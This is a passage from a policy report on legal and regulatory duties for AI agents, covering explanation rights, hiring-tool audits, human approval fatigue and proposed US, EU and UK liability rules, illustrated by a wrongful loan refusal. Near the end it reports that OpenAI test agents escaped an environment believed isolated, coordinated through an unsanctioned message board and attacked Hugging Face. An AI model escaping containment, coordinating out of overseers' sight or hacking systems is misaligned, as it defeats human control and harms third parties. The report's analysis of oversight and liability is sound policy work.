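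The customer who lost her photographs would therefore do better in Germany than in England if the accident were her only evidence. A German court could presume a defect from an obvious malfunction, and it would not matter how careful the company had been. In an English negligence claim, she would need evidence that the company had been careless in a specific way, such as by letting the agent delete 9,000 files without keeping a copy for a month.

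## Do explanation and oversight duties work in practice?

Few people will sue over a refused loan or a rejected job application. Duties to inform, explain and supervise help those who don't sue only if organisations carry them out and people can use the information they receive. These duties are too new for anyone to have measured how well they work for AI agents. The closest evidence concerns a New York City law on hiring software, requests under the GDPR, and experiments in which people check AI output.

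### New York's hiring audits

Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required New York City employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and tell applicants about the tool. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and race. If the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio and relies on publicity to push employers towards fairer tools.

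For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for employers' audits and notices in autumn 2023 as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audits (5%) and 13 notices (3%) among 391 employers. Only 14 of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city had published an audit.

Nobody outside the companies can tell how many of them broke the law, even though these numbers look bad. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they use a tool in any of these ways, so two companies with identical software can have different duties. When Wright and colleagues followed up by email, 23 of the 26 employers that replied said the law did not apply to them. The researchers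 call this situation "null compliance" because a missing audit could mean a breach, an exemption or no tool at all.

The published results were also suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would score below that threshold. Some of the auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. Not publishing can be rational, because the fine is at most $1,500 a day per violation, or about $550,000 a year, and a bad ratio could help someone win a much larger discrimination claim.

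Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected the 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. They also showed that missing data could hide a bad result. In an invented example, a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the women's rate is 0.9 times the men's. Another 100 applicants did not state their sex. If 50 of them were men, of whom 25 advanced, and 50 were women, of whom 10 advanced, the true ratio is (55/150) / (75/150), or about 0.73.

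New York City did little to find violations of its AI hiring law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department in charge had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of the violation, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

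The commissioner had told the city council that the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination, had been given no new resources for the law, and had received few complaints (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). After the audit, the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full. It declined to create a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, or to research why complaints were so rare. An applicant who never receives a notice has no reason to complain, so a low number of complaints is poor evidence that employers comply.

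Other laws could fail in the same way. California's rules on automated decisions also depend on how far the technology replaces human judgement, and the deployer knows far more about that than anyone else. An employer whose agent rejects 500 applicants a week could claim that its recruiter makes the decisions, and applicants would struggle to prove otherwise. Colorado's lower threshold leaves less room for such claims.

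### What people receive when they ask

Under the GDPR, individuals can themselves ask for the reasons for a decision. Dexe and colleagues (2022) recruited home-insurance customers in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden to ask 26 insurers how their premiums had been set. Each insurer received one request from a real customer, so that it would answer as usual.

Two insurers never replied, and three replied without naming any factor behind the price. Most of the others listed types of data, such as the customer's address and age. Only four explained how any factor affected the price, for instance by saying that insurance costs less in a neighbourhood with few burglaries. No answer was complete. One insurer replied within two hours and another took two and a half months.

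Dexe and colleagues thought that only three of the 26 had clearly broken the law, all because they answered too late or not at all. It is unclear whether a home-insurance premium is the kind of automated decision that triggers the duty. A Finnish insurer argued that its price was an offer, not a decision, and a Polish insurer argued that automation played only an "auxiliary" role. The requests also predate the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling, which made it harder to withhold an explanation by claiming secrecy. So the study is better evidence of how companies respond to requests under a vague duty than of how they would respond now.

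Its findings still fit other evidence from the period. Custers and Heijne (2022), in *The right of access in automated decision-making*, surveyed data protection authorities in 30 countries and found that organisations rarely or never provide the most meaningful information. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a systematic review, describes research in which 56% of requests needed a reminder before receiving a non-automated answer, and 13% needed more than four.

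There is less evidence from after the 2025 judgment. vzbv (2026), the federation of German consumer organisations, examined advice cases from March to May 2026, when SCHUFA was moving to a new scoring system. People reported that their scores had dropped, sometimes sharply, although they had not changed their behaviour. Because the cases come only from people who sought advice, they do not show how common the problem is. Complaints can lead regulators to act. In September 2025 the Austrian data protection authority ordered a credit agency and an energy company to give a rejected customer an understandable explanation, according to the campaign group noyb (2025), which supported the complaint.

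### Do explanations help people find mistakes?

Researchers usually test explanations by giving participants a task, an AI's answer and sometimes an explanation, then counting how often participants follow the answer when it is right and when it is wrong. Following a wrong answer is called overreliance.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The AI alone was right 60% of the time. If people agree with a share *a* of its right answers and correct a share *r* of its wrong ones, their accuracy is 0.6*a* + 0.4*r*. The last column of the table uses this formula.

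| What people saw | Agreed when the AI was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The answer and its probability | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| The answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The answer and a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People with the language model's explanation used more of its correct answers and were the only group to do better than the AI alone. They also caught more of its mistakes, but still missed more than half of them. They rated these explanations highest for clarity and trust, so a lender that surveyed its reviewers would probably hear that the explanations worked well.

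Other experiments had worse results. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) cites eight works on explanations that increase overreliance, including cases where people abandoned a correct answer after reading a persuasive but misleading rationale. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking experiment, found that people considered explanations helpful particularly when the AI was correct or highly confident, although they would have needed help most when it was confidently wrong.

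The conflict may arise because some explanations are easier to check than others. In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues asked people to solve mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made verifying the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze alone. By contrast, checking a fluent argument about an LSAT question takes nearly as much work as answering the question. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) lists telling people how uncertain the AI is as another approach with some support. In the LSAT experiment, however, showing probabilities slightly lowered people's implied accuracy.

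These findings are another reason to show the lender's reviewer the evidence itself. A well-written paragraph explaining why the applicant cannot afford the loan could make the review worse.

Unlike the people in these experiments, the applicant knows that she has a job, so the single word "unemployed" is enough for her to find the mistake. Explanations probably help affected people most when the system has a fact about their lives wrong, and much less when it has weighed correct facts badly. Hardly anyone has tested this directly, or measured whether people who receive better explanations succeed more often when they challenge decisions. Dexe and colleagues did not study what customers thought of the insurers' answers, and left that question to future research.

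### People who approve everything

The AI Act and many other rules also rely on human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, because they defer to the algorithm too often or overrule it in the wrong cases. He also argued that the policies make flawed systems look safe and shift blame onto the people who operate them. He would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before they start using it.

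Data on AI agents now support the first part of his criticism. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are harmless, so this figure alone is weak evidence. The company therefore had an outside firm run a test with 1,053 paid professional testers, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

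Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in making human review look bad. The testers also worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, and people may be more careful with their own files. But the programmer Simon Willison agreed that confirmation fatigue is real, even though he pointed out that the automated check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

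If one employee of the lender had to approve all twelve steps for each of the 300 applications that the agent refuses in a day, they would have to make 3,600 approvals. In an eight-hour day with no breaks, that leaves eight seconds for each, which is too short to read six months of bank transactions. The employee would also reach 50 approvals in under seven minutes, and by 50 approvals Anthropic's testers were refusing only about 5% of dangerous commands.

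Anthropic's data suggest that people pay more attention to larger decisions. When the agent presented a plan for approval, users rejected it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for single commands. Some of those rejections must have come from users changing their minds about what they wanted rather than catching a mistake. Approving the plan at step 2 also would not have prevented the mistake at step 6.

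The lender would do better to send its employee fewer cases. If a rule picked out the 24 refusals a day in which the agent's entries conflicted with the bank data, the employee would have 20 minutes for each. To get the kind of evidence that Green wants, the lender could also test its reviewers as Anthropic's contractor did, by planting a few wrong refusals each week and counting how many they catch.

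### Simple models, outcome tests or reasons?

The disappointing record of explanations has led some critics to prefer other remedies. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that organisations should use models simple enough to need no separate explanation. She reasoned that an explanation of a complex model cannot be completely faithful, because if it were, it could replace the model. She also denied that simpler models must be less accurate, at least for data that fit in a table with meaningful columns. One example is a short list of rules about age, sex and past offences that predicts whether someone will be arrested again about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool with a secret formula used by American courts.

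Rudin's argument applies well to step 9 of the loan, where the lender could replace its scoring model with a table of points that anyone can add up. But the mistake happened at step 6, when a language model interpreted a sentence, and no simple model can interpret arbitrary sentences. Instead of using a language model to determine employment, the lender could treat anyone who received a salary in the past 40 days as employed. That rule would have classified this applicant correctly, and an employee could explain it in one line. Rudin's proposal is therefore most useful for deciding which of an agent's steps need a language model. It offers little for an agent that answers complaints or negotiates with suppliers, because those tasks consist almost entirely of free text.

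Simple models also don't guarantee that people will notice errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see how a simple model worked predicted its output better but were worse at spotting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information.

Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale, in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), doubted that a right to an explanation was the best remedy. Such a right leaves enforcement to individuals, who seldom have the time or knowledge for it, and one person's explanation cannot reveal that a system disadvantages a whole group. They had more hope for impact assessments, certification and better design. The insurance study supports their first point, since a customer who received a list of data types could do little with it.

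One important advantage of testing an agent's outcomes is that nobody has to understand its trajectory or trust its reasoning trace. But New York's law used a form of outcome testing, and it went badly. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the law's rules left auditors to decide how to get access to a system and what evidence to collect. An annual audit also goes out of date quickly if the supplier replaces the agent's language model a month later.

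Audits also find only what somebody thought to measure. The lender searched its logs back to January and found 24 wrongful refusals, including the applicant's. It had refused about 39,000 people in that time, at 300 per working day, so the errors were 0.06% of refusals. An audit by sex and race would almost certainly have missed them. The lender found the fault because one applicant complained and someone traced her case.

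Individual requests can also supply data for testing outcomes. noyb's *Over 40,000 CRIF queries* (2025) pooled more than 28,000 scores from the answers that 2,440 people had received from CRIF, an Austrian credit agency. Women averaged 547 points and men 522, and scores rose by about 2.6 points per year of age. The participants were volunteers, so these averages may not hold for all Austrians. The analysis also could not establish why CRIF's scores differed. The report describes age as apparently the greatest influence, but quotes noyb's founder, Max Schrems, saying that scores depend mainly on address and that age matters little. CRIF could resolve this disagreement by explaining how it calculates the scores.

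Another defence of explanations does not depend on what they achieve, so none of the experiments can refute it. Margot Kaminski's *Binary Governance* (2019) separates instrumental reasons for regulating automated decisions, such as correcting errors and bias, from concerns about dignity and justification. On the dignity view, an organisation that makes a serious decision about someone without giving reasons treats her as an object to be sorted, even if the decision is correct and she does not intend to contest it.

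If a lender owes an applicant the reasons for its decision, it does not meet that duty by sending her a fluent letter that its agent made up, even if the letter satisfies her. Nor would a points table meet it if the lender never showed her the result, or an audit showing that the agent treats most people fairly. The argument for giving reasons is strong for loans, jobs and benefits. It is much weaker for the thousands of trivial choices an agent makes in a day, such as which delivery slot to offer first, and people would soon stop reading the explanations if they received one for each.

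## Which new duties have been proposed for AI agents?

Existing duties mostly depend on what an organisation does with a system, not on whether the system is an agent. A lender that refuses an applicant credit, for example, owes her reasons whether it used an agent or a simple formula. Governments, regulators and scholars have now proposed duties specifically for agents, ranging from limits on what an agent may do alone to rules on who pays when one causes harm. Almost none of these proposals is law yet.

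### Restrict the agent and supervise it

Singapore's technology regulator published a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. Under the framework, companies should limit in advance which tools and data an agent can reach, make specific people accountable for the agent, and test and monitor it. They should also choose checkpoints where a person must approve an action, especially one that is hard to undo.

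The framework is voluntary, so the companies that most need it can ignore it. Even so, if a lender ignored precautions that a regulator had published and its competitors had adopted, a claimant could use this in court as evidence of carelessness. The framework might not help a refused applicant even if the lender followed it. A refusal is easy to reverse, so the lender might put its checkpoints at large payments and leave refusals to the agent.

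In spring 2026, six national cybersecurity agencies issued joint guidance on agents, which is also advisory. Security advice helps when an attacker could take over an agent or misuse its permissions. Nobody attacked the loan agent, and even a perfectly secure agent could have recorded the applicant as unemployed.

The four UK regulators in the DRCF published a foresight paper in March, before their October joint statement, which created no new duties. The paper distinguishes five levels of autonomy, according to *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026). *The Future of Agentic AI* (DRCF, 2026) describes most agents in use as needing close supervision and handling only a few steps, which places them near the lower end. The paper recommends clear thresholds for when an agent must ask for human approval. It also suggests mapping multi-agent systems to make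 it easier to establish who was responsible for an error. The regulators stress that none of this indicates their current or future policy.

The paper's summary does not specify thresholds, which is defensible because no single threshold would suit both expense claims and loans. But knowing its agent's level of autonomy would not help the lender much in choosing a threshold. If the agent asked an employee about every refusal, the employee would get 300 requests a day and would probably soon approve them without reading them. If it asked only when its entries conflicted with the bank transactions, it would have asked about this applicant.

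The British proposal most likely to acquire legal weight is the ICO's. On 8 October 2026 the ICO opened a call for evidence on agents, which closed on 20 November. The 37-page document covers six themes:

- data security
- transparency
- accountability
- automated decisions
- fairness and purpose limitation
- lawful processing.

For each theme, the ICO describes the difficulty, sets out what it expects of organisations and asks how they deal with it. The document is not binding, but Rijo reports that the answers will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which the ICO will take into account when it enforces the law. According to Shadow AI Watch, regulations that took effect on 12 May 2026 require the ICO to write this code. Arnold & Porter's *UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) advises companies that use AI, as well as those that develop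 it, to start assessing their systems before the code is published.

The code could settle how detailed an explanation an applicant in Britain must be given, which the Data (Use and Access) Act leaves open. The ICO asked developers, deployers and experts for evidence, but people whom an agent has refused are unlikely to respond, so the ICO may hear more about the burden of providing explanations than about the need for them. It can partly correct for this through the complaints it receives and the public consultations it has promised on its guidance about automated decisions.

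### Identify the agent and register it

People and businesses dealing with an AI agent often cannot tell who runs it. If an agent books 500 hotel rooms and cancels them all on the last day, the hotel has 500 names and an IP address but may never find out which company ran the agent.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposed three measures. Identifiers would tell other parties that they were dealing with an agent and which one it was. Real-time monitoring would flag suspicious behaviour, and activity logs would let investigators review what the agent had done. This was a research proposal with no legal force. The paper also discusses the main danger of the proposal, which is that whoever monitors agents also monitors the people who use them, and may gain a good deal of power by doing so. The danger is smallest for identifiers, because a hotel dealing with an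 agent, for example, needs to know whom to contact but not everything else the agent did that day.

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield wants registration and identification regimes for autonomous agents. Companies have to register before they can trade under their own name, partly so that others can find and sue them. Her proposal would bring agents into a similar system, but it would need legislation.

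*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a register that would list each agent as a legal object attached to at least one identified person or company. Each agent would carry machine-readable legal terms, and software would check its actions against them as it worked. The person responsible could also revoke the agent's authority. Blycha and colleagues argue that today's technical protocols can establish that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it.

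Dishonest operators would not register their agents. The usual answer is that hotels, banks and other businesses could turn away unregistered agents, as Blycha and colleagues recommend. This would work against anonymous agents, but less well against an operator that registers its agent to a company with no money. To address this, a register would also have to require insurance or proof of funds.

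A register also leaves open how to divide the blame, even though it gives the victim the name of a party involved. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that no legal regime yet apportions responsibility among the model provider, the vendor of the agent's software framework, the operator of its tools, the deployer and the human reviewer.

The loan applicant already knew that the lender had refused her, so she would have learned something new from registration only if an outside company had run the employment sub-agent. She could then have found out whom to ask about its reply.

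### Keep some acts for people

The law could set checkpoints for AI agents instead of asking deployers to choose their own. *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* (Hacker and Holweg, 2026), a working paper on EU law, proposes two ways to do this. Under a "traffic light" system, the authorisation an agent needs would depend on the operational risk of the task. A statutory list would also specify legal acts that nobody may delegate to an agent.

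In the lender's case, for illustration, fetching a credit file could be green, so the agent may do it alone. Refusing a loan could be amber and need an employee's approval. Starting a lawsuit over an unpaid debt could be red. A legislature might put acts such as dismissing an employee on the list of things an agent may never do.

A list like this is easy to understand and enforce, but risk depends on circumstances as well as on the type of act. For example, a €40 refund is trivial for most customers but serious for someone who cannot pay the rent. The amber category also relies on human approval, which often fails when people must give it hundreds of times a day. These problems affect the list of acts forbidden to agents less, because a deployer cannot comply with a ban by having someone click "approve" without checking. If that list stayed short, people might also have time to do those acts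 properly themselves.

Article 22 of the GDPR already places a similar restriction on solely automated decisions that significantly affect people. Hacker and Holweg's list would apply even without a significant effect on a particular person, because it concerns whether an agent can validly perform a legal act.

Another proposal, in a US Senate draft bill, would bar an agent acting for a consumer from passing its authority to other agents without the user's specific consent, according to FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents*. This would make long chains of sub-agents easier to follow, but it would also produce more consent requests, which users may accept without reading, as they do with cookie banners.

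*Acting with AI* (2026) would put the duty on the developer instead, through a "Reasonable Agent Standard" for negligence cases. A developer would meet it by building the agent so that it and its user have to keep planning together. An agent that runs for weeks would need more than one permission at the start. The user would also have to confirm what happens next at certain points, and the logs would have to be detailed enough to reconstruct when the agent drifted from the user's instructions. Courts could apply this standard by examining the interface and the log, without judging whether a language model's output was reasonable.

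A less attractive consequence of the proposal is that if a user has a proper way to review the agent's work and knowingly switches it to autonomous mode, the log would record that the user had relaxed control. This may be fair to an informed consumer. But an employee whose manager expects them to process 300 applications a day has little real choice, and could take the blame as the nearest human. The standard also concerns the relationship between an agent and its user, and the loan applicant was not the user.

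### Be loyal to the user

A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a lawyer, must put another person's interests first. Human agents generally owe this duty to the people they act for. Several writers have proposed a similar duty for AI agents because a provider can easily profit at its user's expense. For example, if hotels pay commission to the provider of a booking agent, the agent may recommend the hotel that pays the most.

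The most developed proposal is the AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, introduced on 21 July 2026. Large online platforms would have to admit agents that consumers had authorised, on the same terms as the consumers themselves. In return, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the agents' providers would register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, and certify that they comply with duties including these:

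- follow the user's instructions and avoid self-dealing
- act with the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person
- keep auditable records in real time
- never use the user's data for advertising or behavioural profiling.

No contract could waive these duties. The FTC could remove a provider from the register, and penalties could be calculated for each user affected. A provider certified by a recognised body would be presumed to have complied, though others could rebut that presumption. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act* (2026), a summary of an earlier draft, justifies the loyalty duty on the grounds that agents have access to people's email, shopping accounts and credit cards.

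The bill does not settle who bears the loss when an agent makes a mistake. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets one that costs far more than expected. The agent may have been loyal to the user and still misunderstood the request, and the bill does not allocate the cost among the user, the hotel, the platform and the provider.

*AI Agents Are Not Agents*, published in December 2026, raises a deeper objection, that fiduciary duties blur the provider's continuing control over the system. Someone who hires an estate agent deals with an independent person who can be sued, whereas the provider of an AI agent can change its model, prompts and permissions at any time. If the law treats the software as the fiduciary, it directs attention to software that owns nothing and away from the company that decides how it behaves. *Data Governance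 for Generative and Agentic AI* notes a related problem, that the law enforces a human agent's loyalty through remedies against that agent.

This objection is strong against putting the duty on the software, but weaker against putting it on the company, as *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) proposes. The paper argues that a developer becomes a fiduciary by undertaking to exercise judgement for users and inviting them to rely on how it maintains the system, and that power over their interests is not enough on its own. On this account, the developer's continuing control is part of the reason for the duty. Warner's bill also applies to providers in practice, although its wording often refers to agents. Lawmakers could remove most of the confusion by naming the provider in every duty.

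A duty of loyalty would not have helped the applicant, because the lender's agent was working for the lender. If she had applied through an agent of her own, it might have added a covering note explaining her recent change of job, which the form had no room for. This would have helped only if her agent was good and the lender's agent read the note.

### Make the agent itself answerable

A more radical proposal would make the agent a legal person with its own money. In a 2017 resolution, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, in the long run, giving the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons", making them liable for any damage they caused. An agent with this status might hold a fund or an insurance policy, and a victim could sue it without working out which of the companies involved was at fault. The resolution was not binding, and the Commission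 did not act on the idea.

More than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter against legal personhood for AI agents in 2018, and most lawyers who have written about it still object. Their practical concern is that companies would use agents to avoid liability. If a company gave its agent a fund of €50,000, earned millions from its work, and the agent then caused a loss of €2 million, the victims would share only the €50,000. An agent also has no reputation or liberty to lose, so the prospect of a judgment against it would not make it more careful.

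Supporters of legal personhood for AI agents can reply that the law already accepts limited companies, which are artificial persons and can also run out of money. They could also require every agent to carry enough insurance. But the insurance would then pay the victim, and the law could just as well require the deployer to buy it, so personhood would add very little except another defendant.

Some scholars propose that AI agents should have legal duties but no rights or property. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* calls such an agent a "legal actor". The proposal is part of a plan for "law-following AI", meaning agents designed to refuse illegal actions even when the person they work for orders them. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of the field, describes the plan's aim as preventing "AI henchmen". The plan requires a way to judge whether an agent's action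 is illegal, and courts normally make that judgment only about someone with a recognised legal status. If agents were legal actors, a court could find that an agent had broken competition law, just as it could find that a person had.

Under this plan, the duty would work mainly through design, by telling developers what their agents must refuse to do. A duty means little if nobody can punish a breach, but a legislature could make the people and companies behind the agent face the consequences. It could get much the same result more simply by holding the deployer responsible for any action that would have been illegal if a human had done it. This simpler rule seems preferable unless treating the agent as a legal actor achieves something it cannot. Neither rule would have changed the loan decision, because the agent misread a fact rather than choosing to break the law.

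### Lawsuits or new rules?

In the United States, much of the argument is about whether agents need new duties at all. The Trump administration thinks the threat of lawsuits will do more for safety than new regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build" (Stanciuc, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, 2026, citing a Bloomberg story of 10 October). In September, AI executives signed a White House commitment to controls and audits that the president called "morally binding" (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026).

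This position is attractive because courts can apply old principles to machines that no legislator foresaw, and a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it without waiting for instructions. But it works only if people can win lawsuits over that harm, and an incident in July made that less certain.

OpenAI was testing advanced models in an environment it believed was isolated when agents based on those models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. A METR investigation cited by Davis Wright Tremaine found that more than 1,200 agents had coordinated through an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them had carried out the attack. The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof of intent. The attack could happen without anyone at OpenAI intending it, and it is hard to say what it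 would mean for the agents to intend it. Stanciuc reports a warning from Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, that present law might hold nobody liable if an agent did something criminal by human standards.

Weil's warning is most convincing for criminal law. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that civil courts could use state tort law and the FTC's ban on unfair and deceptive practices. Even so, he urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November in a case that is now testing the existing rules. The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

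Congress has several proposals before it:

| Proposal | What it would do | State |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Create a federal right to sue AI developers under product liability rules, and deployers in some cases | Bill from 2025 |
| AI AGENT Act (Warner) | Open platforms to consumers' agents and impose loyalty duties | Before the Senate Commerce Committee since July 2026 |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | Let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers take reasonable steps to prevent harm | Under negotiation in September 2026 |
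| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | Make developers and operators liable for hacking by agents | Introduced at the start of October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act (Trahan) | Make developers liable for harm even if they took reasonable care | Draft released in October 2026 |

A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, addresses the problem of intent by judging the company's conduct instead of the agent's. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes separate tests for developers and operators. A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. Both could face civil and criminal penalties. *AI firms should be held liable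 for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes the bill in similar terms.

If the test for operators counts only actual knowledge, an operator that never examines what its agent can do is less exposed to liability than one that does. Hawley had earlier described the plan as making users liable for reckless deployment. That would be a better rule, because ignoring an obvious risk can be reckless.

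Under Representative Lori Trahan's draft, liability would not depend on what a developer knew. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Strict liability is often criticised for treating careful and careless companies alike, but careful companies would still pay less because their agents would cause less harm. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million and prevents $5 million in expected harm, but no court would ever discover that it was missing. Under negligence law, the developer saves $2 million by leaving it out. Under strict liability, leaving it out would lose the developer $3 million overall, so it has a reason to install the safeguard. This argument is particularly strong for agents, because outsiders often cannot reconstruct what went wrong.

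More seriously, Blycha and colleagues worry that if deployers faced strict liability but had no practical way to manage or insure the risk, they might stop using agents even where the agents did more good than harm. A legislature could respond with a cap on damages or a transition period, though either would leave some victims with less compensation.

Strict liability also gives a company less reason to explain what happened, since it can pay the victim without finding out. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes an approach that would have the opposite effect, by offering immunity from liability to companies that accept measures such as outside audits and disclosure. A company might well be more candid if its records could not be used against it. But the people harmed would lose their right to compensation from the company, which is hard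 to justify unless a public fund compensates them.

The AI LEAD Act matters more to deployers than the bills about hacking. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that deployers could be liable if they modified a system without authorisation or misused it, but could ask the court to dismiss the claim if the developer was available and solvent. In the text from the Senate Judiciary Committee, the definition of a deployer includes someone who uses a system for personal purposes. A person who uses an agent to book a family holiday would therefore be a deployer under this bill, but not under the EU AI Act.

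Another Senate proposal would cover financial harm and make contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limit liability, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. Covering financial harm could help people who lose only money, whom the EU's product liability rules leave out.

The duty-of-care draft would also let the government block unsafe models. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a new power for the commerce secretary to ask for evidence, and Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that the draft would override state AI laws. If it overrode Colorado's rules on automated decisions without replacing them, a person refused by an agent would lose more than she gained from a duty to prevent catastrophes.

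None of these proposals is likely to pass in its present form. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bills it hasn't passed by then will lapse. Democrats won both chambers in November and are preparing their own bills on testing, consumer safeguards and company liability (EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026)), but Trump could veto them. I expect liability bills to have better prospects than bills on licensing or mandatory testing, since Hawley, many Democrats and the administration all say that AI companies should pay for the harm they cause, though they disagree about whether the law already requires this.

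### Would any of this have helped the applicant?

Most of the proposals protect people who use agents or organisations that agents attack, and the loan applicant is neither. She needed something that would interrupt the agent between the false entry at step 6 and the refusal at step 11, or help her correct the mistake afterwards. The proposals on approval thresholds come closest to meeting that need, but they would have worked only if the lender had chosen the right trigger for approval and shown its employee the bank transactions. The table assumes that each proposal had been in force where she lived.

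| Proposal | Would it have helped her? | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints and thresholds (Singapore, DRCF) | Yes, if the agent had to ask an employee whenever its entries conflicted with the bank data | Step 10 |
| Cybersecurity guidance | No, because nobody attacked the agent | None |
| The ICO's statutory code | Possibly, if it required a full explanation and the logs to support one | After step 12 |
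| Identifiers, monitoring and logs (Chan and colleagues) | A little, because a log would help to trace the mistake | After step 12 |
| Registration (Hadfield, Blycha and colleagues) | Only if an outside company had run the sub-agent | Step 5, in tracing who was responsible |
| Graded authorisation (Hacker and Holweg) | Yes, if refusals needed approval from someone who saw the evidence | Step 11 |
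| Reasonable Agent Standard | Probably not, because she was not the agent's user | None |
| Loyalty duties (Warner) | Not from the lender's agent, but an agent of her own might have explained the new job | Step 1 |
| Agents with their own assets | No, unless she could prove a loss that the law compensates | After step 12 |
| Law-following agents | No, because the agent misread a fact | None |
| Liability for hacking (Hawley and Murphy) | No | None |
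| Wider product liability | Possibly some money, if the law covered financial loss | After step 12 |
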